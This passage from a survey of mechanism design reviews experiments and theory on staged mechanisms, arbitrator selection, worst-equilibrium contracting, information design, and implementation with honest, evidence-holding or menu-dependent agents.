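The results support the theoretical claim that staged mechanisms are fragile, but they differ in detail from the simplest version of the theory. Aghion and colleagues calculate a mixed equilibrium for players who are risk-neutral and care only about money. In it, buyers who see "70" never lie, but sellers who see "20" sometimes challenge a report of 20, hoping the buyer will take the challenge as evidence of a high value and accept the offer. With 5% noise this should happen 28.5% of the time, which is not far from the observed rate. The additional lies by buyers fit a different mixed equilibrium, which arises if buyers also like to retaliate against sellers who challenge them. Buyers with no desire to retaliate could also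 lie in equilibrium if sellers expected them to refuse every offer, but Aghion and colleagues thought sellers were unlikely to expect this.

Experience may explain part of the effect. Buyers lied 26 percentage points more often in the noisy rounds than in the rounds with exact information when the noisy rounds came first, but only 11 points more often when they came second. All sessions with 1% noise began with the noisy rounds, so comparing them with the exact rounds that followed probably overstates how much damage such a small doubt does.

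### Revenge against justified challenges

In the Melbourne experiment, buyers whom sellers had caught lying nearly always accepted the offer that followed. Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2014), in *Handing Out Guns at a Knife Fight*, found the opposite in a similar mechanism with many possible values. A seller could first spend effort to make the good more valuable. The buyer then reported its value, and the seller could challenge the report. Buyers typically understated the value slightly. Sellers seldom challenged these lies, and when they did, buyers refused about 80% of the resulting offers. After a refusal, both sides paid fines and no trade took place.

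Refusing costs the buyer money, so the theory for selfish players rules it out. But by that stage the buyer has already paid the fine, and the refusal may cost the buyer very little and the seller a great deal. If the good is worth v and the offer price is p, a buyer who refuses gives up v − p. The seller loses the price, the buyer's fine F_B, which would have gone to the seller, and the seller's own fine F_S. The cost to the buyer of taking one dollar from the seller is therefore

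(v − p) / (p + F_B + F_S).

Suppose the good is worth 200 and each fine is 100. After a report of 190, the offer might be 195. Refusing it in revenge costs the buyer 5 and the seller 395, so the buyer loses just over one cent for each dollar the seller loses. After a report of 100 and an offer of 105, the buyer loses about 31 cents for each dollar.

In the Melbourne experiment, a buyer had to give up 45 to take 75 from the seller, so revenge cost 60 cents per dollar. Aghion and colleagues chose the payments to make revenge unlikely. Estimates from Fehr and colleagues' data suggest that people would pay between 17 and 46 cents to take a dollar from a seller after a justified challenge. That range can explain why buyers accepted nearly all the offers in Melbourne and refused most of them in Fehr and colleagues' experiment.

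Random mistakes are a less convincing explanation, because they would also have led buyers to accept offers they should have refused. Two weeks before the experiment, Fehr and colleagues gave subjects a questionnaire about how readily they retaliate. Buyers who scored high were more likely to tell small lies, as expected if they knew they would refuse the offer and thought sellers knew it too.

Changing the payments didn't solve the problem. When Fehr and colleagues gave buyers a stronger reason to be honest, small lies became rarer, but buyers still refused many offers, and some overstated the value because they feared sellers would challenge truthful reports. In a version with lower fines, only 34.5% of reports were truthful. Many buyers reported the lowest possible value and accepted the challenge that followed. Buyers who told small lies still refused 65% of the offers.

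The subjects could also choose to trade without the mechanism. Most pairs abandoned the original version, and only about 35% kept either of the altered ones. Maskin had asked why the market doesn't supply such mechanisms if they work so well. One reason may be that people who have tried them prefer not to use them.

### Redesigning the staged game

Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021), in *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms*, add the desire for revenge to the theory. In their model, a player who feels badly treated will give up some money to reduce the other player's earnings. The paper's online appendix (2021) proves that whenever the price is supposed to depend on the value, some distribution of vindictiveness, the same for buyers and sellers, leads buyers to lie in some cases in every equilibrium of the standard staged mechanism. The problem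 arises when a vindictive buyer meets a less vindictive seller, who lets the lie pass because he or she expects the buyer to retaliate.

Fehr and colleagues' alternative, the retaliatory-seller mechanism, makes sellers feel wronged when they should challenge a buyer's lie, so that their wish to retaliate offsets their fear of the buyer's revenge. In the laboratory it produced high rates of truth-telling and efficient trade. However, Fehr and colleagues show that it dominates the standard mechanism in one theoretical sense but not in another.

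Chen, Holden and colleagues (2023), in *Getting dynamic implementation to work*, changed the order of reporting with a two-stage mechanism in which both parties report the state at the same time, so neither has to make a report and wait for the other to judge it. The mechanism fully implements any social choice function under initial rationalizability, which assumes that players expect each other to be rational at the start but may abandon that expectation after a surprising move. Truth-telling should therefore not depend on how a player interprets an unexpected challenge, which was a weakness of the older staged games.

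The simultaneous-report mechanism did well at inducing truth-telling, whether or not subjects knew the state exactly. It also led both parties to invest efficiently before trading, and it outperformed several earlier mechanisms. Subjects given the choice were willing to use it. These results are the most encouraging so far for staged mechanisms. They suggest that the earlier failures came from particular features of the games rather than from the general idea of making people reveal what they both know.

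### Choosing an arbitrator

De Clippel, Eliaz and Knight (2014), in *On the Selection of Arbitrators*, compared two much simpler procedures. Many arbitration agencies let the two parties to a dispute choose an arbitrator by veto-rank. With five candidates, each party strikes out two names and ranks the other three. The arbitrator is the candidate with the best combined rank among those struck by neither party, and a lottery breaks ties.

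If both parties are honest, the result is Pareto efficient and neither party gets someone worse than their third choice. But honesty may not be an equilibrium. For example, a party that expects the other to veto a bad candidate can use its own veto on the other side's favourite. De Clippel and colleagues prove that no procedure in which both parties move at once can guarantee both properties in equilibrium.

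The proposed alternative is shortlisting, in which one party names three of the five candidates and the other chooses one of them. The first party does best by listing the other party's bottom two candidates and, from the other party's top three, the one it likes most itself. The result then has both properties.

The experiment used 158 students at New York University, 70 for veto-rank and 88 for shortlisting. They played 40 rounds, ten with each of four pairs of rankings, and earned from $1.00 for their first choice down to nothing for their last. In the table, the first party always ranks the candidates a, b, c, d, e. A bad outcome is one that is inefficient or gives someone a candidate they rank below third.

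| Second party's ranking | Honest subjects, veto-rank | Bad outcomes, veto-rank | Bad outcomes, shortlisting |
|---|---|---|---|
| e, d, c, b, a | 50% | 27% | 18% |
| b, a, c, d, e | 43% | 9% | 3% |
| c, b, a, d, e | 31% | 12% | 11% |
| e, c, a, b, d | 26% | 21% | 10% |

Shortlisting did clearly better except with the third pair of rankings, where the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. With those rankings, the first party can propose a, d and e, which leaves a as the second party's best option. It could also offer b, which both parties rank second. Nearly all the bad outcomes occurred because the second party responded to a list of a, d and e by choosing d or e, which left both worse off. Many first parties seem to have expected this, since 42% included b.

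De Clippel and colleagues attribute the revenge to the first party's apparent greed. With the second pair of rankings, the first party could also push through a, but no compromise was available, and few people retaliated. The researchers cite an earlier experiment by Armin Falk and colleagues in which one person offered another an 80/20 split. People rejected this offer 44% of the time if the proposer could have offered an equal split, but only 18% if the proposer had no alternative.

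The two pairs also differed in the cost of revenge, which complicates the comparison. With the third pair, a second mover who picked d instead of a gave up 25 cents to make the other party lose 75, or 33 cents for each dollar the other party lost. With the second pair, revenge cost at least 50 cents per dollar. The first mover's preferred outcome was also more unequal with the third pair, paying $1.00 and $0.50 instead of $1.00 and $0.75. These differences may explain some of what looks like a response to greed.

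### Confusion, experience and stakes

The effect of practice helps to separate confusion from the other causes of bad outcomes. When the two parties' rankings were exactly opposed, 41% of veto-rank outcomes were bad if subjects met this case at the start of a session, compared with 11% if they met it at the end. Subjects evidently needed time to understand the procedure. With the fourth pair of rankings, practice reduced bad outcomes under shortlisting from 16% to 6%, but under veto-rank they rose from 19% to 24%. Experienced players can use veto-rank more skilfully, but it still has bad equilibria and provides no way to coordinate on a good one.

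Confusion was not the main cause of the lies in the Melbourne experiment either. Sellers' mistakes in the challenge stage had largely disappeared by the tenth round, but buyers were still lying in close to 40% of cases at the end of follow-up sessions of 30 or 40 rounds. The buyers understood the game well enough to respond correctly to a challenge, but they wrongly predicted what the sellers would do.

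Better instructions and more practice should reduce confusion. Pessimistic beliefs are harder to correct because people avoid the choices that would disprove them, so the designer has to remove the possibility they fear. Revenge can persist even when everyone understands the game and predicts it correctly. People take revenge less often when it costs them more, but it was cheap in any mechanism that let a seller punish a small lie with a large fine.

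The sums at stake were small. Subjects in Barcelona earned about $10 on average, and those in the main Melbourne experiment about 51 Australian dollars. People may be less willing to take revenge when it would cost them thousands, even if each dollar of damage cost them the same. But a seller with a large contract also has more to lose from a refusal, and might challenge even fewer lies.

The subjects were also mostly students who met anonymously and changed partners, whereas people who write a contract usually know each other. A long relationship could make revenge less attractive, or it could make old grievances matter more. Maskin suggested to Aghion and colleagues that parties who design their own mechanism would discuss how to play it, which might reassure an honest buyer. The Melbourne experiment did not include such discussions.

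De Clippel and colleagues examined evidence from professional negotiators, using New Jersey arbitration cases from 1985 to 1996, when the state's employment commission used veto-rank. They found 249 instances in which an employer considered the same two arbitrators in two cases and neither arbitrator had decided a case for that employer in between. In about a third of these instances, the employer reversed its ranking of the two. One would expect such reversals if employers ranked arbitrators strategically, though some employers may have wanted different skills in different disputes.

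## Designing for the worst equilibrium in contracts and information, 1999 to 2026

The mechanisms in these experiments are meant to implement a rule fixed in advance, and any bad equilibrium counts as a failure. Since the late 1990s economists have also studied designers who have a payoff of their own, such as a firm's profit. *Contracting for Coordination* describes such a designer as maximising a "payoff guarantee across equilibrium outcomes", which means choosing the contracts whose worst equilibrium gives the designer the highest payoff. The designer can then weigh the benefit of ruling out a bad equilibrium against the payoff given up to do so.

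### Two workers and a bonus

This example is based on a model the economist Eyal Winter published in 2004. A firm's two workers share a project that succeeds for certain if both make an effort, with probability 0.5 if only one does, and 0.25 if neither does. Effort costs each worker 1. The firm sees only whether the project succeeds, so it can offer bonuses for success but can't pay for effort directly.

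If the other worker works, effort raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 1, so a bonus of 2 just covers the effort cost of 1. If the other worker shirks, effort raises the chance only from 0.25 to 0.5, so the bonus must be 4. With bonuses of 2, it is an equilibrium for both to work, but also for both to shirk. If one shirks, the other expects 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 from shirking and only 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0 from working.

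To remove the bad equilibrium, the firm must make at least one worker willing to work even if the other shirks, which takes a bonus of just over 4. The other worker can then count on this effort, so a bonus of just over 2 is enough. The total bonus rises from 4 to just over 6, and the two identical workers earn different amounts.

The higher cost can change what the firm does. If success is worth V to the firm, it can guarantee itself about V − 6 by paying for effort, or V/4 by paying no bonuses, so paying for effort is better only if V is more than 8. A firm that trusted its workers to choose the good equilibrium would pay for effort whenever V was more than 16/3 (about 5.33).

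Winter proved that the best public contracts always pay every worker a different bonus if and only if each additional worker's effort raises the chance of success by more than the previous worker's. Winter's (2024) lecture slides on the result, *Incentives and Discrimination*, give an example with three workers whose effort costs are 1, 1.00001 and 1.00002. Their optimal bonuses are 8, 4.00004 and 2.00004, so negligible differences in cost determine which worker earns about four times as much as another.

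### Divide and conquer

Ilya Segal had already studied the wider problem of a principal who contracts with several agents when each contract affects the other agents. In *Contracting with Externalities*, Segal (1999) asked when such contracts lead to inefficient outcomes. When offers are public, the inefficiency comes from trade's effect on agents who refuse to take part. In *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities*, Segal (2003) examined what happens if the principal can't steer the agents to a preferred equilibrium, or can't offer them different contracts.

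Suppose a messaging service is worth 4 to a buyer who uses it alone, and 10 to each of two buyers if both use it. A seller who could choose the equilibrium would charge each buyer 10 and earn 20. But at that price, nobody buying is also an equilibrium. To guarantee two sales, the seller can charge one buyer just under 4, which makes buying worthwhile whatever the other buyer does, and charge the other just under 10. This strategy, known as divide and conquer, earns nearly 14. If the law requires equal prices, the seller can guarantee only about 8. Equal prices would not reduce the seller's revenue if the seller could choose the equilibrium, so price discrimination here serves only to coordinate the buyers.

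### Keeping the ranking secret

Winter's result assumes that workers know each other's contracts. Halac, Lipnowski and Rappoport (2021), in *Rank Uncertainty in Organizations*, showed that a firm can guarantee effort more cheaply if each worker sees only their own.

In the two-worker example, a worker who thinks the other will work with probability q needs a bonus of 4/(1 + q). This is 4 if q is 0, 2 if q is 1, and 8/3 if q is one half. Two workers who are both unsure therefore cost 8/3 each, which is less than the average of 3 for one pessimist and one optimist.

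The firm can create this uncertainty by secretly drawing a whole number k between 1 and m, then giving k to a randomly chosen worker and k + 1 to the other. Each worker sees only their own number and bonus. The bonus is just over 4 for number 1, just over 2 for number m + 1, and just over 8/3 for every number in between.

A worker with number 1 works whatever the other does. A worker with number 2 thinks the other is equally likely to have 1 or 3, and so expects the other to work with probability at least one half, which makes 8/3 enough. The same argument then applies to number 3, and so on. A worker with the highest number knows that the other has the number just below it and will work, so 2 is enough. Joint effort is the only equilibrium, and the expected total is just over 16/3 + 2/(3m).

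| m | Expected total of the two bonuses |
|---|---|
| 1 (the workers know who ranks first) | 6.00 |
| 2 | 5.67 |
| 3 | 5.56 |
| 10 | 5.40 |
| 100 | 5.34 |

Halac and colleagues prove that no scheme can cost the firm less than 16/3. As the firm's cost approaches this limit, both workers almost always get the same bonus, so paying identical workers differently is now a mistake. In this example, ranking the workers openly is best for the firm only if one worker's effort cost is at least four times the other's.

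The scheme relies on the same step-by-step reasoning as the Abreu–Matsushima mechanism, and few laboratory subjects carried such reasoning far. But the firm doesn't need a long chain of it, since m = 3 already achieves two thirds of the possible saving.

The firm's advantage depends on secrecy. If workers can prove to each other what their contracts say, there is an equilibrium in which everyone does so, because colleagues assume the worst about anyone who refuses. The firm then does no better than with public contracts. Halac and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why many employers forbid staff to discuss pay. It also means that pay transparency rules could make unequal pay more attractive to a firm, although real pay gaps may have other causes.

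The firm must also be able to commit to its lottery over contracts, because private offers can otherwise work against it. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2017), in *Private contracting with externalities*, find that divide-and-conquer offers can't arise in equilibrium if each agent sees only its own offer and doesn't change its beliefs about the others' offers when its own is unexpected. *Robust Contracting with Career Concerns* (2025) studies workers who also care about their reputation with future employers, and finds that random bonuses help only if contracts are private and the employer wants effort in every equilibrium.

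*Unraveling Coordination Problems* (2023) gives another reason why equal pay can be optimal in teams. When agents are slightly uncertain about their situation, the best rewards no longer treat identical agents differently.

### Choosing what people know

Sometimes a designer can't change people's payments but can decide what they learn. In *Implementation via Information Design in Binary-Action Supermodular Games*, Morris, Oyama and Takahashi (2024) study this problem when each person chooses whether to take an action and is more willing to take it if others do.

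In their main example, two investors decide whether to invest. The state is good or bad with equal probability, and only the designer observes it. Investing costs 7 for investor 1 and 8 for investor 2. It returns 9 in the good state and 0 in the bad state, plus 3 in either state if the other investor also invests.

| | Good state, alone | Good state, together | Bad state, alone | Bad state, together |
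|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investor 1 | 2 | 5 | −7 | −4 |
| Investor 2 | 1 | 4 | −8 | −5 |

The designer wants as many people as possible to invest. If the designer could choose the equilibrium, the best policy would be to tell investor 1 nothing and to always advise investor 2 to invest in the good state, but only 80% of the time in the bad one. Investor 2 would break even by following the advice, as long as investor 1 invested, and on average 1.9 people would invest. But if each investor expects the other to stay out, nobody invests.

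A cautious designer can instead announce the bad state half the times it occurs. When there is no announcement, the state is good with probability 2/3. Investor 1 then expects −1 from investing alone and 2 from investing together, while investor 2 expects −2 and 1. There is still an equilibrium in which neither invests.

The designer therefore also draws a secret order in which investor 1 comes first with probability 2/3. Suppose each person considers investing on the assumption that the other will invest only if the other comes earlier in the order. Neither knows the order, so their expected payoffs are

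(2/3)(−1) + (1/3)(2) = 0 for investor 1, and
(1/3)(−2) + (2/3)(1) = 0 for investor 2.

If the designer announces the bad state slightly more than half the time, both payoffs become positive. Private numbered signals, like those in the bonus scheme, can then make investing the only equilibrium whenever there is no announcement. Anyone who gets the lowest number is almost certain that the state is good, and so invests. That makes investing worthwhile for anyone with the next number, and so on. The average number of investors can come as close to 1.5 as the designer likes.

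Morris and colleagues define a condition called sequential obedience, which requires that the designer can find a random order in which everyone strictly prefers to act even if they expect only those before them to do so. The condition is necessary for an outcome to occur in the equilibrium with the least action. It is also essentially sufficient if people have no reason to ignore the designer's advice and there is some state in which everyone would act regardless of the others. Winter's contracts satisfy the condition with a fixed order, and those of Halac and colleagues satisfy it with a random one.

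### Questioning an informed party

Two papers from 2026 apply worst-case reasoning to designers who need information from others. In *Adversarial Elicitation*, Iakovlev (2026) considers a principal who must choose an action between 0 and 1. The best action for the principal depends on the state, which an agent knows. The agent always wants the highest possible action, like a bank that wants a good score from its auditor.

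Suppose the principal commits fully to a plan that assigns an action to each message. The agent's preferences are the same in every state, so any messages the agent is willing to use must be equally attractive in every state. The agent might then choose between them at random, regardless of the state. In the worst equilibrium, the principal does no better than by choosing an action without consulting the agent.

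Iakovlev shows that partial commitment can do better. Suppose there are two states, and the principal follows the plan half the time and otherwise chooses freely after hearing the message. The plan prescribes 0 after the message "low" and 1 after "high". If a(low) and a(high) are the principal's free choices, the agent is willing to use both messages only if

½ · 0 + ½ · a(low) = ½ · 1 + ½ · a(high), or a(low) − a(high) = 1.

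The principal must therefore freely choose 1 after "low" and 0 after "high". The principal would make these extreme choices only when certain of the state, so the agent must always say "low" in the high state and "high" in the low state. These reports are false, but the principal can infer the state from them with certainty.

The plan works badly in this case because it prescribes the wrong action every time. But if the principal follows the plan 99% of the time, the agent's expected payoffs from the two planned responses need to differ by only about 0.01. The principal can then use the information by choosing lotteries that the agent likes about equally but that suit the principal in different states.

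With more than two states, the best guarantee generally comes from a single yes-or-no question. In one insurance example, the insurer's payoff is about 0.21 without communication, 0.23 in the worst equilibrium of the best such scheme, and 0.27 if the insurer can choose the equilibrium. With only two states, the guarantee equals the best possible payoff under Iakovlev's assumptions. Iakovlev interprets the plan as an algorithm that decides most cases and the free choices as those of a human who decides the rest.

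The guarantee does not cover equilibria in which the agent always sends the same message. Iakovlev leaves them out because none of these schemes can remove them.

Whitmeyer's converse to the revelation principle covers every attitude a designer might take between full optimism and full pessimism about which equilibrium the agents will play. A designer who gives the worst equilibrium even 1% of the weight will sometimes need messages beyond the agents' reports of their own types. If the agents know how likely each type is but the designer doesn't, and at least two agents have more than one possible type, even a fully optimistic designer can't always rely on mechanisms that ask agents only for their own types.

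Whitmeyer's result on payments is more encouraging. Suppose two agents each have a high or a low type with equal probability, and the designer adds a bet that agent 1 wins if their reports match and agent 2 wins if they differ. If the other agent is honest, the bet is worth zero on average, so it doesn't affect the incentive to tell the truth. But if agent 2 reports "high" too often, agent 1 gains by reporting "high" as well, which gives agent 2 a reason to switch.

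If the stakes are high enough, each report must therefore occur about as often as it would if everyone were honest. When types are independent and agents care only about their own type, an agent is affected only by how often the others make each report, not by whether those reports are true. Honesty is then each agent's best reply, so it is the only equilibrium.

### Is the caution worth its price?

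A designer who always plans for the worst equilibrium may pay for unnecessary protection. With bonuses of just over 2, each worker in the firm gets about 1 if both work and 0.5 if both shirk. Both workers prefer the good equilibrium, so they may well reach it without the extra payment.

Let q now be the probability that they end up shirking. The cheap contracts then give the firm (1 − 0.75q)(V − 4) on average, while the safe ones give it V − 6. The safe contracts are better if

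q > 8 / (3(V − 4)).

If the project is worth 20, the risk of shirking must exceed one in six to justify them. If it is worth 100, a risk of 3% is enough. Ignoring q therefore makes most sense when failure would be very costly or the firm has no idea how its workers will behave.

Morris and colleagues give two reasons to take the bad equilibrium seriously. The first is Russell Cooper's 1994 argument that people stick to their past actions unless changing is the only reasonable choice, so a team used to shirking may continue. The second is that in some of Segal's applications, the designer's worst equilibrium is the best one for the agents, so they have a common interest in playing it.

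Ruling out bad equilibria can also cost less than the two-worker example suggests. Halac and colleagues note that if one worker's effort makes the other's less useful, a bonus large enough to sustain joint effort also makes effort worthwhile when the other worker shirks. The bad equilibrium then doesn't exist, and the firm pays nothing extra. In Whitmeyer's setting the extra cost is close to zero, but agents must be able to cover bets that may be large.

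*Informational Puts* (Koh, Sanguanmoo and Uzui, 2024) studies a designer who can release information while people are deciding. The designer stays silent as long as they choose the desired action, and gives them new information if they start to lose faith. In the paper's coordination games, this policy makes the designer's preferred equilibrium the only one.

Cautious contracts may be optimal even if the designer does not assume the worst. One common way to predict behaviour in the messaging example is to add up the buyers' gains as they join one after the other, (4 − p₁) + (10 − p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the prices they pay. If the sum is positive, the prediction is that both will buy, so the seller can earn at most 14, and divide and conquer guarantees almost that much. Chan, in *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts*, proves for a large class of contracts that a single divide-and-conquer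 scheme is optimal under every prediction more pessimistic than this one.

For the two workers, the same method predicts joint effort when each has a public bonus of just over 8/3. Guaranteeing joint effort with public contracts therefore costs the firm an extra two thirds of a unit, almost all of which it can avoid by keeping the contracts secret.

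## Honest, boundedly rational and altruistic agents, 2008 to 2026

Almost all of the theory so far assumes that agents are selfish, care only about outcomes and rank them consistently. Laboratory subjects often behaved differently, and since about 2008 economists have studied what a designer can implement when these assumptions fail. Even a slight preference for honesty can make monotonicity unnecessary, but under one form of altruism the designer can implement fewer rules than when agents are selfish.

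### One honest voter

A partially honest agent lies when lying gets them a better outcome and otherwise tells the truth. Dutta and Sen (2011), in *Nash Implementation with Partially Honest Individuals*, show that if there are at least three agents and at least one is partially honest, every rule that satisfies no veto power is implementable in Nash equilibrium. The designer needn't know which agent is partially honest.

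Their mechanism uses the same messages as Maskin's, but a single dissenter can't change the outcome. If all agents, or all but one, agree on a state and an outcome that the rule accepts in it, the designer chooses that outcome. Otherwise an integer game decides. The proof has three cases:

1. Suppose all agents report the true state and the same acceptable outcome. Nobody can change the outcome alone and nobody is lying, so this is an equilibrium.
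2. Suppose all agents agree on a false state. A partially honest agent can report the true state instead without affecting the outcome, and prefers to do so. The lie is therefore not an equilibrium.
3. Suppose the agents don't all agree. At least n − 1 of them can then start the integer game, or are already in it, and can win it. In equilibrium they must all be getting a favourite outcome, which is acceptable by no veto power.

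Maskin's proof that implementable rules are monotonic fails for honest agents at the step where an equilibrium carries over from one state to another. That step assumes that if an outcome hasn't fallen in anyone's ranking, nobody has a new reason to change their message. But an honest agent does have a new reason, because a report that was true in the first state is false in the second.

Plurality rule is therefore implementable in this setting, although it isn't monotonic. If all seven voters in the earlier example report state 1 when the state is really 2, one honest voter is enough to break the agreement.

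The theorem also holds under Bayesian Nash equilibrium if one particular agent has a positive probability, however small, of being partially honest.

The experiment by Brown and colleagues gives some idea of how realistic the assumption is, because a beginner's report never affected their own pay. With explicit statements, the rate of truth-telling was roughly 65%. If each of three agents independently had that chance of being partially honest, about 96% of groups would include at least one who was. But honesty was much rarer with neutral labels, so a designer who relies on it has to word the messages so that a false one feels like a lie. The mechanism also still needs an integer game, so Jackson's objection applies.

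Honesty helps less when there are only two agents. The designer still needs a common punishment for mismatched reports. None exists if Alice ranks a first and b last, Bob does the opposite, and the rule accepts both a and b. Dutta and Sen conclude that the Pareto rule isn't implementable for two agents with strict rankings, even if both are partially honest. If the number of outcomes is even, no rule that treats both agents alike and all outcomes alike is implementable either.

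But efficient rules for two agents no longer have to be dictatorial. For example, a rule can choose a fixed outcome x whenever x is Pareto-optimal, and otherwise accept every Pareto-optimal outcome that both agents prefer to x. Since neither agent ever likes x better than an accepted outcome, x can always serve as the punishment. This rule is implementable even if only one agent is partially honest.

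### A fine instead of an integer game

Some mechanisms use honesty without an integer game. Matsushima (2008), in *Role of honesty in full implementation*, found that a small dislike of pointless lies can remove unwanted equilibria in mechanisms that use only small fines. According to Dutta and Sen, Matsushima also showed in 2008 that every social choice function is implementable by eliminating strictly dominated messages in rounds. That result requires at least three agents, all of whom know the state and suffer a small loss from lying, and a designer who can use lotteries and small fines.

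Kartik, Tercieux and Holden (2013), in *Simple Mechanisms and Preferences for Honesty*, need only two agents and two rounds of elimination. Their idea works well in the earlier trade example, where a good is worth 14 or 10 to a buyer and the price should equal its value. The buyer and seller report the value at the same time. The buyer pays their own reported value, plus a fine of 5 to a third party if the seller's report is different.

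The seller's report affects only whether the buyer pays the fine, so a seller with even a slight preference for honesty does best by telling the truth, whatever the buyer reports. A buyer who realises this has no reason to lie about a good worth 14, because lying saves 4 but costs 5. Overstating the value of a good worth 10 also costs the buyer money, so both tell the truth. The earlier mechanism for this problem needed three stages and relied on subgame perfection.

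The general result requires a condition that Kartik and colleagues call separable punishment. For each outcome the rule might choose, there must be a substitute that the honest agent likes equally well in every state, but that the other agent always finds worse than the right outcome. Fines provide such substitutes. In an exchange economy, the designer can take away one person's goods and leave the other's unchanged. Elections without payments generally have no such substitutes.

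Since this mechanism uses only strict dominance, it still works when agents have slight doubts about the state, and it has no bad mixed equilibria. Holden, Kartik and Tercieux (2012) show in an earlier version of the paper that other simple mechanisms can have bad mixed equilibria even if everyone prefers honesty. Suppose three agents each report one of three states, and the designer follows any two matching reports but fines everyone heavily if all three differ. In the only pure equilibrium, all three agents report the true state.

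Now suppose the true state is 1, and the agents are indifferent between the outcomes for states 2 and 3. Agent 3 reports state 2, while agents 1 and 2 each choose at random between 2 and 3. At least two reports always match, so nobody is fined. But an agent who switched to the truth would risk making all three reports different, so they all keep lying.

The two-report mechanism has its own weakness, which is that the seller has no money at stake, so any other small motive could outweigh honesty. A resentful seller can get an honest buyer fined without losing any money, and a friendly or bribed seller can confirm a false report. Laboratory subjects often retaliated even when it cost them money, so a mechanism that makes retaliation free is risky.

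### When agents can prove something

Agents may also have documents or other evidence that exists only in some states. *Implementation with Evidence* (Kartik and Tercieux, 2012) replaces Maskin's condition with evidence monotonicity. Roughly, a preference reversal can now involve combinations of an outcome and a piece of evidence. A rule can therefore drop an outcome if what agents can prove, or their cost of proving it, has changed, even if the outcome hasn't fallen in anyone's ranking.

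In the trade example, suppose the buyer has an invoice that exists only if the good is worth 14. The buyer would rather hide it than pay 14. But if both sides have reported a value of 10, the designer can offer to let the buyer pay 9 in return for producing the invoice. A buyer whose good is worth 14 accepts, so the false agreement on 10 is not an equilibrium. If the good is worth 10, there is no invoice to produce, so the offer doesn't affect a true agreement.

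Evidence monotonicity is necessary for implementation, and Kartik and Tercieux show that it is also sufficient when there are at least three agents and the no-veto-power condition holds. Evidence can include statements that agents are able to make whether true or false, but that lower their utility more when false. A preference for honesty has this effect, and even a slight one makes every social choice function evidence-monotonic.

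Evidence is harder to use if nobody knows who has it. In Banerjee and Chen (2022), *Implementation with Uncertain Evidence*, agents know the state, and each privately receives evidence with probabilities that depend on the state. They can withhold evidence but can't forge it. The designer can use payments but knows only a limit on how much the agents care about the outcome, so the mechanism has to work for any preferences within that limit.

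In their main example, a court wants its award to match the plaintiff's damages, which may be low, medium or high. The plaintiff always wants more and the defendant always wants to pay less, so a monotonic function would have to choose the same award in every state. The probability that the plaintiff has a document ruling out low damages is 60% if damages are medium, 40% if they are high and zero if they are low.

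If damages are medium, a plaintiff who has the document can withhold it a third of the time. The document then appears in 0.6 × 2/3 = 40% of cases, exactly the same rate as when damages are high and the plaintiff always produces it. Banerjee and Chen call this a perfect deception. The court can't set different awards for medium and high damages, even though the evidence differs between them.

Their condition, No Perfect Deceptions, requires the function to choose the same outcome in states s and s′ if

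- no evidence that can occur in s rules out s′, and
- every agent can withhold evidence in s so that their reports have the same probabilities as truthful reports in s′.

The condition lets the court distinguish medium damages from low ones. A plaintiff with medium damages could imitate one with low damages by always withholding the document, but the document rules out low damages, so the court can reward the plaintiff for producing it.

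The proof that the condition is necessary is similar to Maskin's. If agents whose preferences are the same in both states can imitate the evidence from s′, they can also imitate an equilibrium from s′. All the evidence an agent has in s is also available to that agent in s′, so nobody has a new way to gain by deviating.

The condition is also sufficient. Suppose that in 5% of cases with high damages, the plaintiff also has a document proving that damages are high. A plaintiff with medium damages can then no longer imitate one with high damages perfectly. The court can offer the defendant a bet that pays $1 if this document doesn't appear and costs $20 if it does. If damages are high and the plaintiff produces all the evidence, the defendant loses 5 cents on average. If damages are medium, the defendant always wins $1, so the bet exposes a false claim that no single document could disprove.

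The complete mechanism is finite, works with two or more agents and covers mixed equilibria, and nobody pays anything in equilibrium. It also doesn't need huge fines when evidence is rare. If a lie could gain someone up to $1 and evidence exposed it only 10% of the time, an ordinary fine might have to be $10 or more. Banerjee and Chen avoid this by asking agents to predict whether their neighbour will disprove the agreed state, and using these predictions to reward the neighbour for producing evidence. They present the mechanism as a way to find out what is possible, not as a practical procedure.

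### When choices depend on the menu

Monotonicity is defined by comparing rankings, but people's choices don't always follow a ranking. A member of a hiring committee might choose candidate b from a, b and c, but switch to a when the list also includes a weaker candidate who resembles a. Psychologists call this the attraction effect. In *Behavioral Implementation*, de Clippel (2012) describes agents by what they would choose from each possible menu instead of by a ranking. Messages form an equilibrium if each agent would choose the resulting outcome from the menu of outcomes they could obtain by changing only their own message.

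For a social choice function f, the condition that replaces monotonicity requires a menu Xᵢ(θ) for every agent i and state θ such that

- in state θ, every agent i chooses f(θ) from Xᵢ(θ), and
- if every agent i also chooses f(θ) from Xᵢ(θ) in another state θ′, then f(θ′) = f(θ).

The condition is necessary for the same reason as Maskin's. Each agent's menu is the set of outcomes that the agent can obtain by deviating from an equilibrium in θ. If everyone makes the same choices from these menus in θ′, the equilibrium is also an equilibrium in θ′. With at least three agents, the condition is also sufficient if the function picks any outcome that all but one agent would choose from the full set.

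When agents have stable rankings, the designer can use lower contour sets as the menus, and the condition reduces to Maskin monotonicity. Without stable rankings, this shortcut fails, because adding an outcome to a menu can change an agent's choice even if the agent doesn't choose the added outcome. The designer then has to search for menus that satisfy the condition.

Designers can sometimes use these biases. Suppose people agree that salad is the best lunch for their health, followed by pizza and then a burger, but their short-term cravings rank the three in reverse. Each person has the willpower to resist only one option more tempting than the one they choose. They pick salad when the only alternative is pizza, but pick pizza when a burger is also available.

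A group can divide the temptations among its members. If one member can switch the group's lunch only from salad to pizza, and another only from salad to a burger, each faces a single temptation and resists it. De Clippel proves that with enough participants, a simple mechanism always produces the option that best serves their long-term goal.

The same idea defines efficiency without requiring rankings. An outcome is efficient if each agent has a menu from which they would choose it, and these menus together contain every outcome. When agents have stable, strict rankings, this is ordinary Pareto efficiency. De Clippel shows that, with at least three agents and three outcomes, the rule accepting all efficient outcomes is Nash implementable whatever the agents' biases.

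Single-valued rules remain difficult to implement. If the possible choice patterns are varied enough, an efficient, implementable function with at least three outcomes must have an agent whose preferred outcome is chosen whenever they prefer that outcome in every menu. But this agent can have less power than an ordinary dictator. In the hiring example, one implementable function follows one member's choice unless that member is prone to the attraction effect, when it follows another member's choice instead.

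### When everyone serves everyone else

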